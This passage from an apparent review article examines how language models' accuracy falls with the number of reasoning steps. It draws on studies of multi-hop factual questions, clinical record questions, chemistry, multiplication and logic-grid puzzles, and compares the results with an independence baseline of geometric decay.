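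Qwen3 failed less often when Yu and colleagues turned on its thinking mode, which let it write up to 16,000 tokens before answering. It failed on 29% of the questions with four facts, 19% with six and 23% with eight, so the failure rate no longer rose steadily with the number of facts. By their own figures, this is a twofold reduction at four facts and about fourfold at six and eight, rather than the three- to fivefold reduction they describe. The model failed on only 4% of ranking questions, previously the hardest type, perhaps because sorting is simple once the dates are written down. It still failed on 53% of successor questions.

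Qwen2.5 has no thinking mode, so Yu and colleagues prompted it to work step by step. Its failure rate fell from 70% to 39% with four facts and from 81% to 56% with eight, but barely changed with two.

They also trained Qwen2.5 on questions of this kind with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers:

| Number of facts in training questions | Failure, 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
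|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6, trained for longer | 0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, trained for longer | 0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training improved accuracy mainly on questions with the numbers of facts it covered. Accuracy on eight-fact questions barely improved until the training included them. The model may have learned a separate method for each number of facts, but a simpler possibility is that it partly memorised the answers. The training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has for those numbers of facts, so they may have been the same questions.

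### Which step goes wrong

In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked at where errors occur within a question, rather than comparing long questions with short ones. Their benchmark has 967 multiple-choice questions with four hops each, and people checked the correct answer to every hop. One question asks which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. The last hop needs both the country and the number, so the question forms a small tree of depth 2.

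Gu and colleagues measured each step in two ways. They first gave the model the correct answers to earlier steps, which measures its node accuracy, and then had it use its own answers instead. When the models answered without written reasoning, their average error rate at step 4 was 28.3% with the correct earlier answers and 33.0% with their own.

Step 4 had a much higher error rate than the earlier steps even with correct inputs, and inherited mistakes added only 4.7 points. Most of the errors at the end of these questions therefore come from the last step itself, although Gu and colleagues conclude that errors amplify along the chain. In the example, the last step requires subtracting 35 from 1968 and then recalling which Irish party was founded in the resulting year. Written reasoning reduced errors at every step, but later steps still had more errors than earlier ones.

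The benchmark also gives a rough conditional gap for four hops. When models got all four single-hop questions right, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Written reasoning added 21.9 points in this group but nothing when the model had got three of the four hops wrong, because it helps a model combine facts but can't supply missing ones.

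Over all questions, including those with missing facts, written reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 55.4% to 73.1% and GPT-5.4's from 49.2% to 70.8%.

### Health records

Questions that professionals ask at work rarely form neat chains of facts. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, used 301 questions that clinicians had written about patients' records at Stanford. Before testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled each question with the number of hops it required, from one to four. In a sample of 50 questions, its labels matched the majority view of three doctors 47 times.

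A one-hop question asks for a single fact, such as a patient's allergies. Two hops means combining two facts or comparing one with a threshold, and three might mean applying a screening guideline to a patient's history. A four-hop question draws on at least four parts of the record. All the models became less accurate between one hop and four:

| Model | 1 hop (111 questions) | 2 hops (46) | 3 hops (42) | 4 hops (102) |
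|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 34.2% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| o4-mini | 36.9% | 34.8% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-billion-parameter version | 28.8% | 34.8% | 21.4% | 11.8% |

The decline is statistically significant for every model but much shallower than under the independence baseline. If each hop succeeded independently at Claude's one-hop rate of 30.6%, fewer than 1% of its four-hop answers would be right. One likely reason is that the hop grades don't count separate steps of equal difficulty. Almost all the one-hop questions ask for a fact, whereas about four fifths of the four-hop questions ask for a piece of writing, such as a summary of all specialist consultations with unresolved recommendations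 flagged, a task that is broad more than deep.

Basu tried to separate the effect of the number of hops from that of question type. On comparison questions, Claude got 50% right at two hops, 27% at three and 20% at four. This is evidence that more hops lower accuracy even within one type of question, though each figure comes from only 16 to 30 questions.

Missing information is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in accuracy. The models saw only 8,000 characters of each record, and about 95% of the records were longer than that. Their most common failure was giving no useful answer, which Claude did on 52% of one-hop questions and 73% of four-hop questions. Basu argues that shortening the records did not cause the decline, because the excerpts for questions with more hops more often contained at least one substantial word from the reference answer, but one matching word is weak evidence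 that an excerpt contained everything needed.

In a better test, Claude received four times as much of each record. Its accuracy did not improve. It was 31% with one hop, 20% with two, 14% with three and 15% with four, so missing text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Basu did not ask for the component facts separately, so we can't tell from the results how often a model found all the facts but failed to combine them.

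Extended thinking made little difference to Claude's accuracy, perhaps because Claude hardly used it. Claude wrote an estimated average of 70 tokens of reasoning for one-hop questions and 136 for four-hop questions, out of 3,000 allowed. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about ten times as much, and its accuracy still declined.

When Basu made Claude write out four steps, accuracy fell to 29%, 17%, 10% and 14%. Invented facts fell from 9.6% of answers to 0.3%, but failures to answer rose from 59% to 76%.

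Basu also added to the excerpt the five passages most relevant to each question. Selecting them by shared words gave accuracies of 30%, 33%, 19% and 23%, and selecting them by meaning gave 41%, 26%, 26% and 21%. Neither method flattened the decline by a statistically significant amount, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit, especially at two and three hops.

### Chemistry with perfect retrieval

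Researchers can remove the need for search by giving the model exactly the passages it needs. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with 1,188 chemistry questions, about 300 for each number of hops from one to four. They used language models to extract relations between substances from recent chemistry papers, link these into chains and turn each chain into a question. Every hop came from a different source text. One two-hop question goes from carbon dioxide to formic acid, then to a type of reaction that uses formic acid in place of toxic carbon monoxide.

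They tested 14 models with and without the passages. Three of them scored as follows:

| Model | Passages given | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 75% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | No | 48% | 45% | 45% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, extended thinking | Yes | 80% | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, extended thinking | No | 46% | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 71% | 54% | 50% | 49% |
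| GPT-4o | No | 40% | 30% | 31% | 27% |

Even with every necessary passage in the prompt, no model scored more than 69% at four hops. But GPT-5 got a quarter of the questions wrong when it needed only one fact and had the passage containing it, and its accuracy was just 7 points lower at four hops. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, dropped 22 points from one hop to four, with most of the drop between one hop and two. The one-hop scores suggest a more limited conclusion than that of Khodadad and colleagues, who take the four-hop scores as evidence that models struggle to combine facts.

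Flawed questions probably account for some of the one-hop errors. When chemists reviewed 120 questions, they rated 10% as poor, mostly because they had more than one valid answer. The grader accepted only the expected one. Khodadad and colleagues also removed any question that every model got wrong. This would have discarded some faulty questions, but perhaps also sound ones that were too hard for every model, so accuracy could really fall more steeply with hops than the results show.

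The wrong answers suggest that models have trouble reading the passages as well as combining facts. In a sample of 50 questions that many models failed, 61% of the errors involved picking the wrong item from the passages, such as the wrong component of a mixture. In the other 39%, the model gave an answer that appeared nowhere in the passages, apparently relying on its memory instead.

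## Multiplication, logic puzzles and the depth of the computation graph

Errors on arithmetic and logic puzzles are much less likely than errors on factual questions to come from a missing fact or a faulty answer key. The problems require little knowledge beyond the multiplication table or the clues, a program can calculate every intermediate value, and researchers can generate problems of any size. Dziri and colleagues used such problems to test the leading models of early 2023 and argued that the failures pointed to a basic weakness of transformers. Much of the later work on multiplication and logic puzzles tests or disputes that argument.

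### Measuring a graph

Dziri and colleagues describe each problem by its computation graph. For 7 × 49, the school method described earlier produces nine values in five layers:

| Layer | Values |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The digits 7, 4 and 9 |
| 1 | 63 (from 7 × 9) and 28 (from 7 × 4) |
| 2 | 3 (the written digit of 63) and 6 (its carry) |
| 3 | 34 (from 28 + 6) |
| 4 | 343 (34 followed by 3) |

A value's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The 34 is in layer 3 because it is the sum of 28, which is in layer 1, and the carry, which is in layer 2.

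*Reasoning depth* is the highest layer number, here 4. *Reasoning width* is meant to show how many values a solver must keep in mind at once, and is here taken as the largest number of values at the same shortest distance from an input. This graph has three values at distance 0, two at 1, three at 2 and one at 3, so its width is 3. (The formal definition gives the most common distance itself, but only the number of values at that distance fits the stated purpose.) *Average parallelism* is the number of values divided by the depth, here 9/4 = 2.25.

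All three measures describe a method of solving the problem. Calculating 7 × 49 as 7 × 50 − 7 gives a shallower graph, and a model that answers immediately might use either method or neither.

### The three tasks

The first task was to multiply two numbers of up to five digits each.

The second was Einstein's puzzle, also known as a zebra puzzle or logic grid. In one example, three people with different names, favourite sports and cars each live in one of three houses. Together, clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" allow only one way to fill in the table. Each intermediate value in the graph is a partly filled table, and each step fills at least one more cell, using as few clues as possible.

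The third task gives a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and asks for the selection with the highest sum that includes no two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is to take the 3 and the 5, for a total of 8. The standard method is called dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the list and calculates the best total available from each position onwards:

best(i) = max(best(i + 1), aᵢ + best(i + 2), 0),

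where aᵢ is the number at position i. For the example this gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, from the last position to the first. A second pass then reads off which numbers to take.

### What the models of 2023 could do

ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Accuracy also fell as average parallelism rose, but bigger problems have more steps and usually more layers, so this correlation doesn't show that breadth caused the drop.

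Solved examples in the prompt barely helped with multiplication or dynamic programming and didn't help at all with the puzzles. When the examples included written steps, GPT-4 did better for most problem sizes, but its accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew.

The models often got parts of the product right even when the whole was wrong. Dziri and colleagues had predicted which parts by calculating how much knowing certain input digits reduces the uncertainty about each output digit. When multiplying two numbers with three to five digits, the last digits of the inputs fully determine the last digit of the answer. Knowing the first digits of the inputs removes 79% of the uncertainty about the answer's first digit, but only 9% of the uncertainty about its second. As predicted, the models got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole answer, so they could produce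 a plausible number without carrying out the full calculation.

To test whether the models had seen too few such problems, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers, up to three by three and four by two digits. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They also chose training problems by the depth or width of their graphs, and GPT-3 then failed on deeper or wider graphs than it had seen. GPT-3 showed the same pattern when trained on written steps, and also on the puzzles and dynamic programming.

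They then trained GPT-3 for 60 passes through the data, far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off. This cost $50,000 and brought no improvement on larger problems. They also trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four by four digits, with one token per digit, to rule out a problem with how GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens. That model couldn't even multiply three-digit numbers reliably. Training GPT-3 on every product up to five digits would have cost an estimated $12 million, or $700 million with written steps.

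Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen before. As evidence, they showed that the sub-calculations behind correct answers appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. This is only a correlation, and simple sub-calculations may be both more common in that data and easier to do.

### Errors layer by layer

To find where written calculations go wrong, Dziri and colleagues compared every value a model wrote with the correct computation graph. They called a value *fully correct* if it and every value leading to it were correct and correctly computed. They sorted the rest into local errors (a new mistake in computing the value), propagation errors (a mistake inherited from earlier values) and restoration errors (a correct value reached by an incorrect computation).

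Dziri and colleagues examined GPT-4 with solved examples in its prompt and GPT-3 after fine-tuning on written steps. In both models, almost all values in the first layers of the computation graph were fully correct, but the share fell steeply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had memorised single steps but could not combine them.

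A constant node accuracy would produce the same growing share of propagation errors, even if putting steps together posed no special difficulty. Suppose each step in a chain has a 5% chance of a slip and no slip is ever undone. At step 20, 36% of values would still be fully correct, about 2% would be local errors, and nearly all the rest would follow from an earlier slip.

The restoration errors are harder to explain by chance. They were frequent in the puzzles and in dynamic programming, which suggests that the models often recalled the right value without deriving it. In multiplication, Dziri and colleagues tested four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from the training on written steps, and found that 82.3% of the correct final answers followed a calculation with at least one error. They suspect that GPT-3's original training data included many of these products with their answers,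 but seldom the intermediate steps.

### A bound for repeated steps

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that accuracy must fall quickly when a model applies the same step repeatedly. Let s(n) be the probability that the value after n steps is correct. A step produces a wrong value from a correct input with probability ε, and the correct value from a wrong input with probability at most c.

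The value after step n can be right in two ways. Either the previous value was right and the step succeeds, which has probability (1 − ε)s(n − 1), or the previous value was wrong and the step corrects it by luck, which has probability at most c(1 − s(n − 1)). Adding the two gives

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c)s(n − 1) + c.

To solve this, first find the level at which the right-hand side would reproduce itself. That is s* = c/(c + ε), the limit given earlier. Subtracting s* from both sides leaves

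s(n) − s* ≤ (1 − ε − c)(s(n − 1) − s*),

so the gap between the bound and its limit shrinks by the same factor at every step. Since s(1) = 1 − ε, the result is

s(n) ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε)).

With ε = 0.02 and c = 0.001, the limit is 0.001/0.021, or about 0.05. At n = 50 the second term is 0.979⁴⁹ × 0.932, or about 0.33, which makes the bound about 0.38. Lucky corrections matter little until the chain is long:

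| Steps | Upper bound on accuracy | Independence baseline |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 38% | 36% |
| 200 | 6% | 2% |
| Limit | 5% | 0% |

The informal version in the paper's main text wrongly states that the probability of a wrong answer "decreases exponentially" with n, although the formulas show it rising towards 1 − c/(c + ε). It also omits the c/(c + ε) term from the formula for finite n, which would make the limit wrong. The full proof in the appendix has the correct formula.

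The bound assumes that ε doesn't depend on the chain's length or on what happened earlier in it. It also assumes that a wrong value is corrected only by luck, with probability at most c, and that ε + c is less than 1. A model that notices a contradiction and goes back to correct it violates the assumption that correction happens only by luck.

A companion result deals with breadth. If an answer combines n independent parts, each wrong with probability ε, and the combining itself is perfect, then accuracy is below

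(1 − ε)ⁿ + cₙ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ),

where cₙ limits the chance that wrong parts still combine into the right answer. In long multiplication the parts are the rows that are added at the end, one for each digit of the second number.

Neither proof uses any property of transformers, so both would also apply to a clerk who makes mistakes at a constant rate and never checks the work. The proofs show what follows from a fixed error rate, but not whether a model's error rate has to be fixed or how low it can be.

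### Learning to multiply without writing the steps

A year later, GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model than GPT-4, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained it to write out the partial products. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed so that the ones digit came first. They then deleted the written steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, until only the question and answer remained, and continued training after each deletion.

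| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, steps written out | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-4 had only five solved examples in its prompt, whereas GPT-2 had a separate set of 808,000 training problems for each problem size. Deng and colleagues therefore didn't test whether a model trained on small numbers can multiply larger ones, which is where GPT-3 had failed. They did show that a small transformer can perform the whole calculation without writing it down, although GPT-2 Small could not fully internalise the steps for 11 × 11 digits. With some of the steps still written, it got over 70% of those problems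 right.

When GPT-4 writes out its steps, its multiplication accuracy falls faster than the independence baseline predicts. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 digit products, and multiplying two seven-digit numbers takes 49. GPT-4 got 77% of the four-digit problems right. If the number of steps grew in that proportion and each step stayed as accurate, the baseline would predict 45% on the seven-digit problems, but GPT-4 got 3%. Its steps must have become less accurate, or less independent, in longer problems. When GPT-4 answers directly, its accuracy falls from 59% on three-digit numbers to 4% on four-digit numbers. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, attribute this drop to interactions between digits, whose number grows with the square of the length.

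In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two two-layer transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. They trained one with written steps, which they gradually removed, and it reached 100% accuracy. The other, trained only on answers, stayed below 1%, as did a 12-layer version.

The failing model got about 81% of single digits right, but nearly every product had errors in the middle. If errors in the eight output digits were independent, about 19% of the products would have been entirely correct. During training, the model first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third lowest. It never learned the four in between, which would be hard to guess from a few inputs according to the calculation by Dziri and colleagues.

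The reason is visible in the arithmetic. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers. The running total in column k is

t(k) = (the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry(k − 1).

The output digit is the remainder when t(k) is divided by 10, and the next carry is the number of whole tens. Column 0 depends on one digit product, but column 3 depends on ten of the 16, because the carry adds the six products from earlier columns to its own four.

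Bai and colleagues could read these running totals much more accurately from the internal vectors of the successful model than from those of the failing one. The successful model's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the products used to compute each output digit. To confirm the diagnosis, they trained a two-layer model on answers alone but added a second objective, predicting the running total at each output digit. Accuracy rose to 99%, so the architecture could represent the calculation even though ordinary training had not produced it.

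*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. However, that model is built only for multiplication, and a language model normally receives numbers as a line of text.

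Written steps help only if each one is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters learned to split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 and compute them correctly. It could also add two numbers almost perfectly, but it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication because the format required it to add as many as nine terms in a single step. In decomposition-tree terms, the leaves were accurate, but the node combining them had too many children.

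Errors in larger models also have a structure. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several small language models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got a low digit wrong, it usually still had the right parity (odd or even). Wrong digits in the higher columns were more often off by one, as they would be after a mistaken carry. The parity result fits with what Bai and colleagues found inside their successful model, where the main difference between the vectors for digits was parity. A model may therefore have part of a value right even when the value is marked wrong.

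Without written reasoning, frontier models can now multiply numbers a digit or two longer than earlier models could. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, compared with GPT-4's 59% in 2023, but that frontier models still can't do five-digit multiplication. Even addition becomes unreliable when the numbers are long. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Only a version of Gemini that could run code stayed close to perfect, and it failed when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

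### Logic grids by size

Logic grids allow a similar comparison for models that reason in writing. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 generated puzzles in 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. It measured size by the number of ways to fill in the grid, which is (N!)ᴹ for N houses and M attributes and ranges from 4 to about 10¹⁷. A puzzle counted as solved only if every cell was right.

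| Model | Small (under 10³) | Medium (10³ to 10⁶) | Large (10⁶ to 10¹⁰) | Extra large (10¹⁰ or more) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The top two models, both reasoning models, solved much larger puzzles than the others, but their accuracy also fell as puzzles grew. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result, so its figures overstate its accuracy on a single run. Model size mattered much less than reasoning, and the largest Llama did well only on the small puzzles.

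The number of possible tables doesn't measure the depth of the computation graph. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 12 cells, as does one with four houses and three attributes, but the first allows 1,296 tables and the second 13,824. A puzzle with many possible tables can also be easy if the clues settle the cells one after another. As a second measure, Lin and colleagues therefore ran each puzzle through Z3, a conventional logic program, and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to back up. A puzzle with no such conflicts can usually be solved by working straight ahead, as in the graphs of Dziri and colleagues, while others require assumptions that may later have to be withdrawn.

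o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Above 30 conflicts the amount levelled off, so the hardest puzzles got less reasoning in proportion to their difficulty.

Repeated attempts are a less effective use of computation. With 128 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o produced at least one fully correct table for 69.1% of all puzzles, compared with 31.7% for a single attempt, but benefiting from this requires a way to recognise the correct table. Choosing by majority vote among 32 attempts raised accuracy only to 38.0%, and more attempts did not help further. Asking GPT-4o to check its own answer raised single-attempt accuracy to 33.0%, and a second check lowered it to 32.1%.

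Irrelevant clues can make a small puzzle hard. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds five red herrings, clues that don't help with the solution, to each puzzle. With these added, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 42% of 4 × 5 puzzles, and GPT-4o mini solved 36% of 2 × 3 puzzles. In ZebraLogic, GPT-4o mini solved 58.8% of the small puzzles, which include the 2 × 3 size. The two sets of puzzles also differ in other ways, but sorting out irrelevant clues is extra work that the computation graph of the solution doesn't include.

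The best score on the ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, according to Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*. That model dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably leaves out most newer ones. To make room for improvement, Skaisgiris and colleagues created 400 harder puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes and as many as 10⁴⁶ possible tables. They tested open models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, first without tools:

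| Model, without tools | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large | New puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 30B, instruct version | 99.4% | 95.7% | 55.0% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 92.2% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 90.9% | 61.1% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |

The thinking version of Qwen3 scored lower than the instruct version, perhaps because Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens of output on the original puzzles. o1-preview had used more than 5,000 on average, so a model that thinks at length would often run out before it could answer. They suggest instead that long reasoning may confuse the model, but the token limit is a simpler explanation. On the new puzzles the limit was 30,720 tokens, and gpt-oss reached it every time without giving a solution, so its 0% reflects the limit at least as much as the model's reasoning.

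The same study also had a program do the combining. The model translated each clue into a formal constraint, and a solver filled in the table. If the solver found no solution or more than one, the model had to revise its translation. With the solver, gpt-oss solved 84.8% of the new puzzles, up from zero. It solved 94% of the smaller ones and 71% of the larger. Since the solver makes no mistakes in combining, the remaining errors come from misreading the puzzle and its clues, and there is more to misread in a larger puzzle.

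### Harder puzzles for newer models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows a similar decline over a wider range of puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind per level. Across ten of these kinds, GPT-5 solved all 50 trivial puzzles, 38 of the easy ones, 33 of the normal ones and 4 of the hard ones. All four hard puzzles it solved were Solo, a form of Sudoku.

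GPT-5 did not always reason longer on harder puzzles. On Galaxies, in which the solver divides a grid into symmetrical regions, it wrote about 21,000 tokens for easy puzzles but 5,400 for hard ones, and it solved none of the hard ones. On Keen, an arithmetic grid, it wrote 40,000 tokens for the hard puzzles and also solved none. On Galaxies it may have stopped before working through the hard puzzles, which would be a different failure from making an error somewhere in a long calculation. Some failures have little to do with difficulty. GPT-5 solved none of the five easy Solo puzzles, writing fewer than 800 tokens for each on average, yet it solved all five at the normal level.

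With more computation, accuracy starts to fall at a higher level of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Most began to fail at the third level of difficulty, while GPT-5 Pro was perfect up to the sixth. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained accurate through the middle levels. The hardest task was a puzzle in which checkers jump over one another. Several models failed at its second level, and GPT-5 Pro again remained accurate longer than the others. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these results describe an earlier generation.

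### Which of the 2023 conclusions survive

*Faith and Fate* observed that accuracy on these tasks falls from almost perfect to almost zero as problems grow. This still holds for models without tools, even those that reason at length. But the problem sizes at which accuracy falls have changed so much that the 2023 percentages are of historical interest only.

Dziri and colleagues were too pessimistic about written steps. They described transformers' step-by-step generation of text as a fundamental obstacle that written steps could not remove. Yet writing out the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 4% to 77%, and later reasoning models solved large logic grids that their predecessors almost never solved. Part of the difference is that the 2023 models wrote out one fixed procedure from beginning to end, whereas o1 often goes back over the clues and corrects itself.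 The assumptions behind the 2023 bound do not cover such revision.

The suggestion that transformers inherently cannot do such calculations is harder to defend, at least for problems of a fixed size. A two-layer transformer can multiply four-digit numbers once training supplies the intermediate totals. The narrower claim about generalisation has not been refuted. GPT-3 failed on graphs deeper or wider than those in its training, and neither Deng and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tested their models on numbers longer than those in training.

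*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a rival explanation for the errors that remain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were given a chain of small calculations, in which each step multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another, with all values between −9 and 9. The task tests only function composition, and all three models could reason before answering. Accuracy stayed high for short chains and then declined smoothly. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the decline to small inaccuracies in how the model attends to its text, which add up until they tip an output to the wrong token. The curve they fit to accuracy has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, so a good fit is weak evidence for that mechanism. But a model that could not compose functions at all should fail on the short chains too.

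## The shape of the decline over many steps

For a chain of N steps that each have accuracy p, the independence baseline is pᴺ, a geometric decay in which each extra step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes. In many published curves, accuracy instead stays close to perfect up to some length and is close to zero soon after. Tests on short problems are enough to predict results on long ones when the decay is geometric, but they reveal almost nothing about where a plateau ends.

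### Telling the two shapes apart

Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps makes the different shapes of decline easier to tell apart. Since ln(pᴺ) = N × ln p, geometric decay appears as a straight line that slopes down from zero. The line's steepness at any point is roughly the error rate per step, so a line that gets steeper means that later steps go wrong more often.

Take two invented models. One makes an error on 1.9% of steps throughout. The other makes an error on 0.1% of first steps, 0.2% of second steps, 0.3% of third steps and so on:

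| Steps | Constant error rate | Its logarithm | Rising error rate | Its logarithm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 83% | −0.19 | 95% | −0.06 |
| 20 | 68% | −0.38 | 81% | −0.21 |
| 36 | 50% | −0.69 | 51% | −0.67 |
| 50 | 38% | −0.96 | 27% | −1.30 |
| 100 | 15% | −1.92 | 0.5% | −5.23 |

Both have a 50% depth of about 36 steps, yet at 100 steps the first succeeds almost 30 times as often as the second. The 50% depth therefore fully describes the decline only when the log plot is straight. In that case it equals ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the 50% depth.

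The line can also flatten out when some answers are right by luck, or when a test mixes easy and hard problems and mostly the easy ones are still answered correctly after many steps.

The shape of the curve also depends on the horizontal axis. In a branching tree with a constant error rate per node, the curve is a straight line when plotted against the number of nodes, but it plateaus and then drops steeply when plotted against depth.

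### Fitting a straight line to three tasks

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, varied only the number of steps in each task, from 5 to 50 in increments of 5. In the first task, the model tracks a 3 × 3 grid of numbers through rotations, shifts and swaps. In the second, it tracks seven variables that hold different digits. In the third, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Each new relationship can imply others, which the model must also update, and at the end the model answers a question about one pair of agents.

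Chapra and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all without extended reasoning, and had them write out the state after every step. They ran 40 trials for each combination of task, length and model, or 6,000 in total, and fitted one value of p to each model on each task.

Claude had the best p on the alliances, 0.863, so its fitted 50% depth is ln 0.5/ln 0.863, or 4.7 steps. On the variables, Claude's p was 0.987, which gives a 50% depth of 53 steps. Gemini had the best p on the grid, 0.930, which gives a 50% depth of 9.6 steps.

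A seemingly high p can still mean near-certain failure on a long task. At 50 steps, a p of 0.92 gives an accuracy of 1.5% (0.92⁵⁰), although Chapra and colleagues write that values above 0.92 leave meaningful accuracy at that length. On the grid, Gemini and DeepSeek both had a p above 0.92, and neither solved any of its 40 problems with 50 steps.

How well does the line fit? The table gives observed accuracy, with the value of pᴺ in brackets:

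| Steps | Claude, variables | Claude, grid | Claude, alliances | DeepSeek, variables |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 98% (94%) | 58% (69%) | 35% (48%) | 38% (79%) |
| 10 | 90% (88%) | 25% (48%) | 5% (23%) | 30% (63%) |
| 20 | 68% (77%) | 8% (23%) | 0% (5%) | 53% (40%) |
| 30 | 58% (68%) | 10% (11%) | 8% (1%) | 35% (25%) |
| 40 | 58% (59%) | 8% (5%) | 3% (0.3%) | 18% (16%) |
| 50 | 55% (52%) | 10% (3%) | 5% (0.1%) | 13% (10%) |

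With 40 trials, the margin of error around an accuracy of 50% is about ±16 percentage points, so a single mismatch means little. Claude's results on the variables stay within that margin at every length, and geometric decay describes them well.

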